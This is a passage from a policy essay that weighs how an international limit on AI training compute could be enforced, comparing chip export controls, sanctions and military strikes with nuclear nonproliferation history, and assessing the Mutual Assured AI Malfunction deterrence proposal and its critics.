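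If China had received all 890,000, this one lawful decision would have added more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved in all the years before it. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November. This was mostly because the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and did not let the first deliveries in until August. Even then, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

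Meanwhile, the official in charge of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The rule on renting came in the same week, at the height of the scandal over Huang. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes an expert who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

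In under a year, the US government went from its largest relaxation of the chip controls to one of its strictest measures. None of these changes needed a new law, and smuggling played no part in the H200 decision. A limit on training would have to survive similar pressure from companies that want to sell and presidents who want a deal.

### What happened to nuclear supply controls

Nuclear exporters have faced the same problems for half a century. After India's test in 1974, the main supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They agree on which goods to export only under safeguards, and since 1992 they have also kept a list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The group has no inspectors or courts, so each government has to enforce the rules on its own companies.

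A. Q. Khan got around these controls for almost three decades. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a firm involved in developing centrifuges, and took designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan. European companies sold Pakistan many of the parts it needed. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, working through trading companies in Dubai and later a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts.

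Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges for a complete enrichment plant and obtained drawings for a bomb. American and British intelligence had been tracking the network for years. In October 2003 they arranged for a ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Another container of parts reached Libya, which reported it to inspectors the following March. By then Libya had given up its weapons programme. It had begun negotiating with Britain and the United States before the seizure, so the interception was only part of the reason.

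The controls leaked badly in this case, but they still slowed Libya down. It had to rely on middlemen for equipment it could not make, and after years of buying it had no working enrichment plant. It had ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received thousands of parts, but not the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that each machine needs to enrich uranium. An incomplete shipment of smuggled chips is still useful, because a buyer who receives half of an order of 10,000 can do half the work and can start as soon as the servers are running.

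Nuclear suppliers also made exceptions to their rules for political reasons. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at Washington's urging, exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade, although an Indian nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

### Whether a leaky control is worth having

China remains far behind in computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, or 14% of the world's total. Without controls it would probably have many more. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia used to earn 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese customers had bought the same share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers have produced, they would own 4 to 5 million. Legal imports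 and smuggling gave them about 0.9 million, roughly a fifth as many. This comparison is crude, since revenue is a poor guide to computing power and Beijing has turned some chips away, but the gap is too large for smuggling to have cancelled out the controls.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap either. When Trump approved the H200 sales, McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its output. He attributes this mainly to limits on the equipment China needs to make advanced chips. Those limits leaked too when TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip components for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. eNCA reports that Huawei's next AI chip should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Huang used to argue, plausibly, that the controls encourage such rivals, but Beijing was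 already trying to replace American chips and kept doing so when Washington offered to sell the H200.

Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. The United States wants a lead over China, and a country that gets a fifth of the foreign chips it would have bought is at a serious disadvantage. Chinese developers have still released models that compete with American ones, so the disadvantage is smaller than one would expect from the chip counts. A ceiling on training is much harder to enforce, because a violator needs only enough computing power to exceed it, however much everyone else has. The chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China could carry out 20 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, or about 2,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP, the size that Scher and colleagues would ban.

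The United States has also had to enforce its controls without help from the buyer's government. Selling restricted American chips is not a crime in China, and Chinese authorities have no reason to help BIS find them. If China joined an agreement to limit training, its own police and customs officers could pursue the dealers whom six American officers cannot reach. That would remove the largest source of leaks for as long as Beijing wanted the agreement to work.

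Of the three explanations for weak enforcement, the chip controls least support the idea that the tools don't exist. Investigators were already investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and once the White House wanted the rule against renting, it took effect within days of publication. BIS had too few staff, which more money could fix. But the US government also spent much of 2026 trying to sell China more chips, so a larger BIS would only have processed the licences faster.

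## Whom sanctions deter

A sanction penalizes a particular act, whereas an export control withholds chips whatever the buyer would do with them. A government imposing sanctions cuts off trade, aid, loans or access to its banks until the target stops, or threatens to do so if the target starts.

On a simple count, sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes have mostly failed. The political scientist Nicholas Miller examined 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a country whose programme was already under way, and judged that three succeeded. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) contains four scholars' reviews of Miller's book on the subject, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), and his reply.

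A count of the sanctions imposed omits every government that gave up seeking a bomb because it expected sanctions. Suppose 20 governments would like a bomb. Fifteen rely heavily on American trade and protection, and they drop the idea when Washington threatens to withdraw both. The other five have little to lose and go ahead, and sanctions then stop one of them. The count would show one success in five, although the policy stopped 16 governments out of 20.

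### Miller's study

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for this hidden effect in data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. The test relied on a change in American law. In 1976 and 1977 Congress required the government to end most aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology on forbidden terms. Presidents could waive the penalty, but the threat was now much more believable. If the threat worked, countries that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start a weapons programme after those laws than before.

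Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that after 1976, the more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to pursue a bomb. He measured dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following three decades. None of the later starters was a firm American ally.

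This also explains why sanctions so rarely stop a programme under way. A government that goes ahead despite a believable threat of sanctions has already decided that the bomb is worth being sanctioned for. Miller expects imposed sanctions to work only if they surprise the government, either because it thought Washington was bluffing or because many more countries joined in than it expected.

### What the critics say

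The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed a few years later. Two of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann and Julia Macdonald, doubted that anyone could fully separate the effects of these changes from those of the sanctions laws. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. Export controls applied to friends and enemies alike, so they wouldn't explain why only America's friends stopped trying.

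American protection is harder to rule out as an explanation. A country that hosts American troops has more to lose from sanctions but also less need for a bomb. Protection alone can't explain the change after 1976, because South Korea had it earlier and started a programme anyway. But Carl Robichaud notes in Asterisk that the United States also renewed its security guarantees in the years after India's test, in return for restraint. Those guarantees may therefore explain some of the effect that Miller attributes to the threat of sanctions.

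Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thought the book neglected the Soviet Union. He argued that the two superpowers had in effect colluded, since each knew that if it let its friends have the bomb, the other would too. Jayita Sarkar objected that Washington had made too many exceptions, including Pakistan, for its policy to be called consistent. Macdonald wanted more evidence of what the threatened governments were thinking. Miller conceded Macdonald's point and blamed closed archives and language barriers.

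The pattern is strong enough to accept that the threat of sanctions deterred some dependent states from seeking nuclear weapons. The number is much less certain, because nobody knows which of them would have forgone the weapons without the threat.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Both countries started their programmes before the sanctions laws existed, when they had reason to think that the United States would tolerate a programme or never learn of it. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began seeking nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

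In 1975 American diplomats warned South Korea that its purchase from France would put at risk a loan for its second nuclear power reactor and, if Seoul persisted, the whole security partnership. About 40,000 American troops were still in the country to help defend it against North Korea. Seoul cancelled the French contract in January 1976, before Congress passed the first of the sanctions laws that June, so in this case a private threat was enough.

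Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons and for uranium to fuel its power stations, but the threat of losing them restrained its nuclear work only while someone was monitoring it. In September 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan promised to do no reprocessing. Washington remained suspicious, and the next year it made Taiwan dismantle the relevant laboratory and temporarily shut down a research reactor. Some work resumed in the 1980s. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, and Washington then forced Taiwan to close the reactor permanently.

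In both cases, civilian nuclear power gave the United States something to withhold. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that this is generally true, because a country with reactors needs foreign fuel and equipment and attracts more monitoring. But the United States could not safely carry out its most powerful threat, withdrawing its troops from South Korea, because that would have given South Korea a much better reason to build a bomb.

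### Iran

Iran had cut most of its ties with the United States after the 1979 revolution, so Washington had little left to take away. The sanctions of 2010 to 2013 worked through other countries that bought Iran's oil and depended on Washington. The United States threatened to shut foreign banks out of its financial system if they handled Iran's oil payments, and the European Union stopped buying the oil. In 2011 the EU had bought nearly 600,000 barrels a day, India 320,000, Japan 315,000 and South Korea 250,000, according to Azernews' *Details of Iran's displaced oil export*.

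The table shows Iran's oil exports beside its enriched uranium. The oil figures come from Azernews, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2018), the think tank EPRINC in *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*, and gCaptain's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026). These sources don't all count the same products. The uranium figures are rounded from IAEA reports.

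| Stage | Oil exports, barrels a day | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, before the oil sanctions | 2.6 million | About 3 tonnes |
| 2013–14, sanctions in force | 1.4 million (2014) | About 5 tonnes (late 2013) |
| Mid-2018, as the United States left the deal | 2.7 million | Under 0.2 tonnes |
| Mid-2020, American sanctions back | 0.7 million | About 1.6 tonnes |
| Mid-2025, before UN sanctions returned | About 2 million | About 9.9 tonnes, including 440.9 kg at up to 60% |
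| September–October 2026, American naval blockade | No crude loaded onto tankers | Unknown |

Iran's uranium stock grew throughout the first round of sanctions and shrank only after Iran got concessions in return. The deal of July 2015 limited Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, containing about 200 kg of uranium, and required it to stop using about two-thirds of its centrifuges. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of material to Russia. American officials estimated that these changes lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, the United States lifted many of its nuclear-related sanctions, including those on oil sales to other countries, but kept most of its other measures, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.

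President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it. Oil exports collapsed faster than in 2012. The Business Standard's *What's at stake for Iran's oil exports amid tensions with the West* cites some estimates for 2020 that are lower than the one in the table, with months below 200,000 barrels a day. This time Iran responded by enriching more uranium, and to higher levels.

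Sales then recovered. EPRINC estimates that Iran's revenue from oil and related products rose from $15 billion in 2020 to $41 billion in 2025, and that China bought 75% to 95% of the exports from 2023 to 2025. Traders used "a range of evasive techniques", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Petroleum Exports to China and U.S. Sanctions* (2025). Washington had deterred banks in Seoul and Tokyo, but it had much less power over small Chinese refineries that did little business in dollars.

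On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany declared that Iran had broken the 2015 deal, which started a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions (S&P Global, *France, UK, Germany trigger Iran sanctions snapback process, threatening oil supplies*, 2025). The sanctions returned at the end of September, but they do not ban oil sales, and China and Russia refused to recognise them. According to the energy analyst Umud Shokri, Iran had prepared by raising its oil output in August to the highest level since 2018.

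After war broke out in February 2026, the US Navy stopped Iran from loading any crude, which sanctions had never done. gCaptain reported in November that Iran still hadn't made major concessions. One analyst thought the Iranian government saw Trump as weakened by the midterm elections and was now asking for more than the White House could accept.

Iran's leaders may also doubt that concessions would bring lasting relief, as Miller argued in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes and remained under sanctions until the invasion. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO helped overthrow its leader. Iran kept to the 2015 deal and lost the benefits anyway. A threat to punish works only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment by complying.

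### Who depends on whom for AI

Countries that want to train large models need imports even more than countries that want nuclear power do. The table lists what a foreign government could withhold from them.

| Input | Who controls it | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Mostly American designers, with TSMC in Taiwan as the main manufacturer | Slowly, because installed chips keep working for years |
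| Chipmaking machines | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines; American and Japanese firms make other essential equipment | Slowly, and only in countries with advanced chip factories |
| Cloud services | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | At once |
| Dollars | The US government, through banks that need access to American finance | Within days for banks, over months or years for the economy |

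By Miller's reasoning, the easiest countries to deter would be those that rely on the United States for both technology and defence. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres around American chips and depend on American protection. Britain, Germany and Japan host American troops and run much of their economies on American cloud services. If Washington really wanted a limit on training, a credible threat would probably keep any of these governments from openly breaking it.

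Some dependent countries could retaliate. American AI companies can't replace TSMC or South Korean memory chips, and TSMC can't replace ASML's machines. Sarkar similarly argued that the United States found it harder to punish its allies in the 1970s because it needed their help to manage the world economy. Miller answered that the United States had still stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programs. But neither country then made anything essential to the American economy.

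Russia, Iran and North Korea have little left to lose from further sanctions, so under Miller's theory they are the most likely violators. They also have few advanced chips, which would be a major obstacle to exceeding a limit of 10^26 FLOP but a much smaller one if the limit were 10^24.

Sanctions on AI training would have to work almost entirely as a threat. Iran agreed to its nuclear deal three and a half years after the oil sanctions began, while a large training run takes about three months. Cutting off access to rented cloud computers could stop a run in progress, but a government with its own chips would finish long before its economy felt the sanctions.

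### Washington and Beijing

No coalition has that kind of leverage over the United States. Its allies could in theory refuse to sell it chips and machines, but they depend on it for their defence and would lose their largest customer. No one could easily cut it off from a financial system based on the dollar, either.

China is the largest trading partner of more than a hundred countries, many of which would refuse to join sanctions or would quietly evade them. The United States has also used up much of its leverage, because it already withholds its most advanced chips from China and doesn't offer to supply them in exchange for limits on training. China would therefore lose little more by breaking a limit. Washington could change this by agreeing to sell China the chips for as long as it kept to the limit.

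China has leverage of its own because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electric motors and chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many goods containing even traces of its rare earths, and that it would judge uses in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later the two governments agreed a truce in which China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies already on it.

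Beijing can thus make the United States give up a trade restriction, but making it give up frontier training would be much harder. A shortage of rare earths would delay new chip factories and data centres but wouldn't shut down those already running, and a long embargo would encourage other countries to build refineries. Each side can, however, make it expensive for the other to impose sanctions. If both wanted a limit, each could restrain its own partners, as Coe thinks the superpowers did with the bomb.

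### When the gain is very large

Suppose a country produces $500 billion a year, and its leaders believe that a forbidden model would add 10% to that for 20 years. If they value future money as much as present money, they expect to gain $1 trillion. Sanctions that cut output by 10% for five years would cost the country $250 billion. Leaders who were certain that these sanctions would come, but too late to stop the training, would still expect a net gain of $750 billion.

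The sanctions could also reduce the gain, because a country needs chips to run a model as well as to train it. Suppose a cut-off from new chips and foreign cloud services removed 80% of the benefit. Punishment would then cost the country $800 billion in lost benefits and $250 billion in other damage. By the condition that deters a violator, *p* × *L* > *G*, its leaders would hold back only if

*p* > 1,000 ÷ 1,050 ≈ 0.95.

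Few governments have ever been 95% sure that others would carry out a threat that was also costly to those making it.

Now suppose that countries that keep to the limit may use the best permitted models, and that this access is worth $600 billion to them. A violator would forfeit it, so the gain from cheating falls to $400 billion, while the difference between escaping punishment and suffering it is still $1,050 billion. The required probability drops to 0.38. These numbers are invented, but they support Coe's argument that a reward for restraint can deter violations just as a penalty can. Coe thought Miller had underrated rewards. Miller denied this, and agreed that rewards had mattered in Iran's case.

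A reward has to be believable too. The country would give up its own chance to train in return for access that a later American president could withdraw, as Trump withdrew the benefits of the 2015 deal. Some leaders would not make this calculation at all. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the Pakistani prime minister who began his country's bomb programme, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to. A government that believed its survival depended on advanced AI could take the same view of sanctions.

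## Sabotage and military strikes

When sanctions are too slow or too weak, a government can try to destroy the forbidden project. Since 1981 Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had a nuclear weapon at the time.

| Attack | What it damaged | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A reactor that had not yet started | Disputed | A larger, secret enrichment programme |
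| Syria, 2007 | A reactor close to completion | No known second attempt | No retaliation |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | From almost nothing to two years | Enrichment kept growing |
| Iran, June 2025 | All three enrichment plants known to be running | Roughly six months, by US intelligence estimates | Inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium |
| Iran, 2026 | Mostly sites for weapon development | None, by the same estimates | A war that has not ended |

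### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq would have struggled to make plutonium there in secret, because French technicians worked at the site and IAEA inspectors visited it.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the raid had set off a secret weapons programme. Until then Iraq had only been drifting towards a bomb. Afterwards Saddam Hussein gave the work money and thousands of staff, who turned to enrichment and built the calutrons that inspectors found in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer also thinks that enrichment was slower and harder than the plutonium route, so the raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb somewhat while making Iraq more determined to build one. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but the programme ended only after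 a war and intrusive inspections.

The attack on Syria worked much better. Israel had missed Libya's purchases from the Khan network, so it reviewed all its intelligence on nuclear work in the region and discovered that Syria was building a reactor in its eastern desert, as Bowen and colleagues recount. Israel told Washington, but President Bush decided against an American strike. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, and after Iraq Bush did not want to attack on that basis. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in September 2007.

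Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which let Syria's government deny that it had lost anything worth avenging. Syria had relied on North Korean help and lacked a scientific workforce like Iraq's, so it could not easily start again. Civil war broke out less than four years after the raid, and nobody can know what Syria would have tried otherwise.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials told reporters that this and related efforts had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in 2013, pointing out that Iran's output of enriched uranium had risen during the same period.

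Stuxnet killed nobody, and Iran did not go to war over it. But it spread to about 100,000 computers around the world, which led to its discovery, and Iran then built up its own hacking forces. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Natanz was the only nuclear target in the first round of strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. On 22 June American forces hit Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan.

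President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Within days, the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the setback at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The agency had low confidence in that estimate, as CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* notes, and the Pentagon soon suggested a setback of up to two years. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* found massive damage in satellite images and called the setback significant.

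American agencies later settled on a figure in between. According to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), they thought before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. Judging by the midpoints of those ranges, the strikes added about six months. The estimate counts from a decision to build a bomb, so it does not expire merely because a year has passed.

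The estimates differ so much partly because some describe the damage to the buildings and others the time Iran would need to make a bomb. Iran lost the plants, but the uranium it had already enriched to 60% may have survived. Going from 60% to weapons grade takes only about 1% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, so a small hidden plant could finish the enrichment.

*Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, published by FDD, a Washington group that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did, because Iran had no working enrichment plant for the first time since 2006. That is a fair point about the plants, but the 2015 deal got most of the enriched uranium out of the country, while the bombing left it there. Iran also stopped cooperating with the inspectors within days of the strikes.

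### The war of 2026

Iran soon began to rebuild. By February 2026 it had repaired some damaged sites, buried the three entrances to the tunnels at Isfahan, and fortified Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, according to *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026).

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (The Algemeiner, 2026) describes an analysis by David Albright's institute, which counted at least six destroyed nuclear-related sites and thought the strikes had greatly lengthened Iran's path to a bomb. The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute saw little new damage to the enrichment plants.

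After two months of war, American intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Reuters reported that this was probably because American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets and few important nuclear sites remained that bombs could safely destroy. Albright argued that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. His view is compatible with the American estimate, because killing experts could make a bomb less reliable without changing how soon Iran could assemble one.

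Inspectors still cannot account for the enriched uranium. The IAEA believes that about half of it was in the Isfahan tunnels, and American officials considered sending ground troops to retrieve it, according to Reuters. AP reported in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) that Iran would at least have diluted the uranium under the memorandum of June 2026, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. By November, Iran was vowing not to give up a "single particle", according to a CBS News headline.

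Construction at Pickaxe Mountain has meanwhile sped up. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* found more road activity there than in any earlier year. Israeli intelligence says Iran has moved centrifuges inside. CSIS could neither confirm nor rule this out, but thought the site was not yet ready for enrichment.

In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported Iran's reply that the attacks had caused the non-compliance the board was complaining about. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that the American naval blockade was still in force on 4 December, and that Trump had said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. By November the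 Pentagon put the war's cost to the American military at $48.3 billion. The war had other aims, but the agencies estimated that it had not delayed an Iranian bomb any further.

### Data centres under attack

The 2026 war also brought the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud-computing company. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that one accident cannot shut down the whole region, but the attack knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

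After Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf, about 60 Amazon services failed or slowed down (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). Banks and payment companies had outages (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Services were still not back to normal ten days later (*Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*).

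Iran's attacks show that a few drones can disable a large data centre, even in a rich country with modern air defences. They are weaker evidence of how long a strike would halt a training project, because these sites mainly served ordinary customers and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training a model.

Iran's strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE are better evidence about retaliation. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that Iran threatened other data centres across the region. Iran could not easily reach data centres in America, so it hit American property in neighbouring countries. A government that bombed a foreign data centre should expect similar attacks on its own companies and partners, and the United States has the most data centres to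 lose.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks already restrains AI development. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

They begin with a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate everyone else. Either way the first state has a reason to stop the project, and anyone tempted to race for dominance should expect sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other would have destroyed it in return. Their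 example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spying on the rival's developers.
2. Covert sabotage that slows or spoils the training.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they say the arrangement must be maintained. Each side must know the steps of escalation and believe that the other would take them, or it might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. The researchers recommend that governments place large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and agree not to fortify their sites. They also call for inspections or other forms of openness, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

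MAIM matters for a training limit because it does not depend on a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective without verification and the threat of force. But MAIM targets projects that could give one state dominance, rather than every training run above a compute threshold. A rival might tolerate many runs of 10^26 FLOP that did not seem to threaten it.

### What the critics say

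A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a rival might never see one moment that justified an attack. The analyst Peter Wildeford raised this problem in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues would watch above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research and design their own successors. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence can work without perfectly sharp lines, as it did in the Cold War. That is true, but companies automate their research one task at a time. A rival would have to choose a point between half automated and nearly all automated, and then convince the other side that it would attack at that point.

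The rival also has to know how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, called this MAIM's observability problem, since a state that counts chips and buildings can miss a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is relatively easy. They also doubt that anyone could safely bury a project, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and remain vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. This is a good answer for the world's largest supercomputers but a much weaker one for a 42 MW site, which would be far easier to put underground or inside an old factory. If development becomes less centralised, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site without revealing secrets, but this would require the inspected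 state's consent.

Saved copies also limit the damage a strike can do. Developers regularly save a model's weights, the current values of its parameters, during training. If they keep a copy elsewhere, destroying the building destroys the chips but very little of the completed work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to strike before a project nears completion, which would prevent a finished model from escaping. The developer could still resume from the saved copy on other chips, which companies with several data centres have in large numbers. A developer that had lost its only site and could not buy more chips would be unable to continue, so a strike delays a project most when export controls also prevent the developer from replacing the hardware.

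The most serious objection is that the leading projects are in the United States and China, both nuclear powers. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in 2025 that MAIM could make conflict between them more likely. Mutual assured destruction discourages a first attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack first, on uncertain evidence, to stop something that has not happened yet. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the early steps are covert and cause little diplomatic damage, and that a well-understood escalation ladder would keep a conflict limited.

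Attacks on nuclear-armed states don't automatically lead to nuclear war. Ukrainian drones hit Russia's strategic bombers in June 2025, and in 2026 Iran struck the town near Israel's Dimona reactor, in what Iranian state television called retaliation for an attack on Natanz. But those countries were already at war. An American president would take a much greater risk by bombing Chinese data centres in peacetime, and Chinese leaders would know that. Covert sabotage is therefore the more credible threat, but Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years at most.

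Sabotage that only breaks the project also makes a weak deterrent, even when it would work. Suppose a government expects to gain $1 trillion from a model and has spent $100 billion on it. If sabotage succeeds, it loses both. By the condition *p* × *L* > *G*, it will hold back only if

*p* > 1,000 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.91.

A government that put the chance of successful sabotage at 60% would still go ahead with training. The last step of the escalation ladder addresses this by threatening other things the government values, but it is also the step most likely to start a war between nuclear powers.

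Since March 2025, companies in both countries have kept building larger data centres, and no government has publicly admitted to sabotaging a rival's AI project. This suggests that the fear of sabotage has not yet stopped either country from racing, but it doesn't settle the matter. Hendrycks and colleagues could say that no project has yet come close enough to dominance to provoke an attack, or that sabotage has happened in secret.

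### Which violators force could stop

| Violator | Physical attack | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | Not believable short of a major war | Possible, but the delay would probably be short |
| A smaller nuclear-armed state, such as North Korea | Very dangerous | Possible |
| A state without nuclear weapons, with one large, known site | Usable, if the attacker accepts retaliation | Possible |
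| The same state, with many small or hidden sites | Unlikely to find them all | Possible only at the sites it finds |
| A company whose government supports the limit | Unnecessary, since police can close the site | Unnecessary |

Force is easiest to use against a state like Syria in 2007, which had a single vulnerable site, little ability to replace it and no wish to fight back. A country without nuclear weapons that had gathered smuggled chips in one large building would fit that description. But many countries that could afford such a building depend on American technology and protection, so the United States would have easier ways to stop them.

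An attacker would also have to decide quickly. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor about six months after getting photographs of it, while it was still unfinished. A 90-day training run would end in half that time. Governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence would justify an attack, or strike while the data centre was still under construction, when its purpose would be least certain.

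How much an attack can achieve depends on the training limit it is meant to enforce. Suppose a state has 30,000 H100s, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in 96 days, and an attacker destroys 90% of them. The remaining 3,000 would need 960 days. Under the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the same state could split its chips among 93 sites of about 320 each, and each site could exceed the limit in 90 days. An attack that destroyed 90% of the sites would leave nine running.

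## Whether governments act once a violation is found

Sanctions and air strikes matter only if a government decides to use them. Archives now show what American officials knew about several nuclear programmes, what they recommended and what their presidents did. This makes it possible to check whether a lack of evidence or something else kept the United States from acting.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union demanded it before supplying power reactors. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). The government then declared seven sites, including a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant and an unfinished reactor that could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium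 a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

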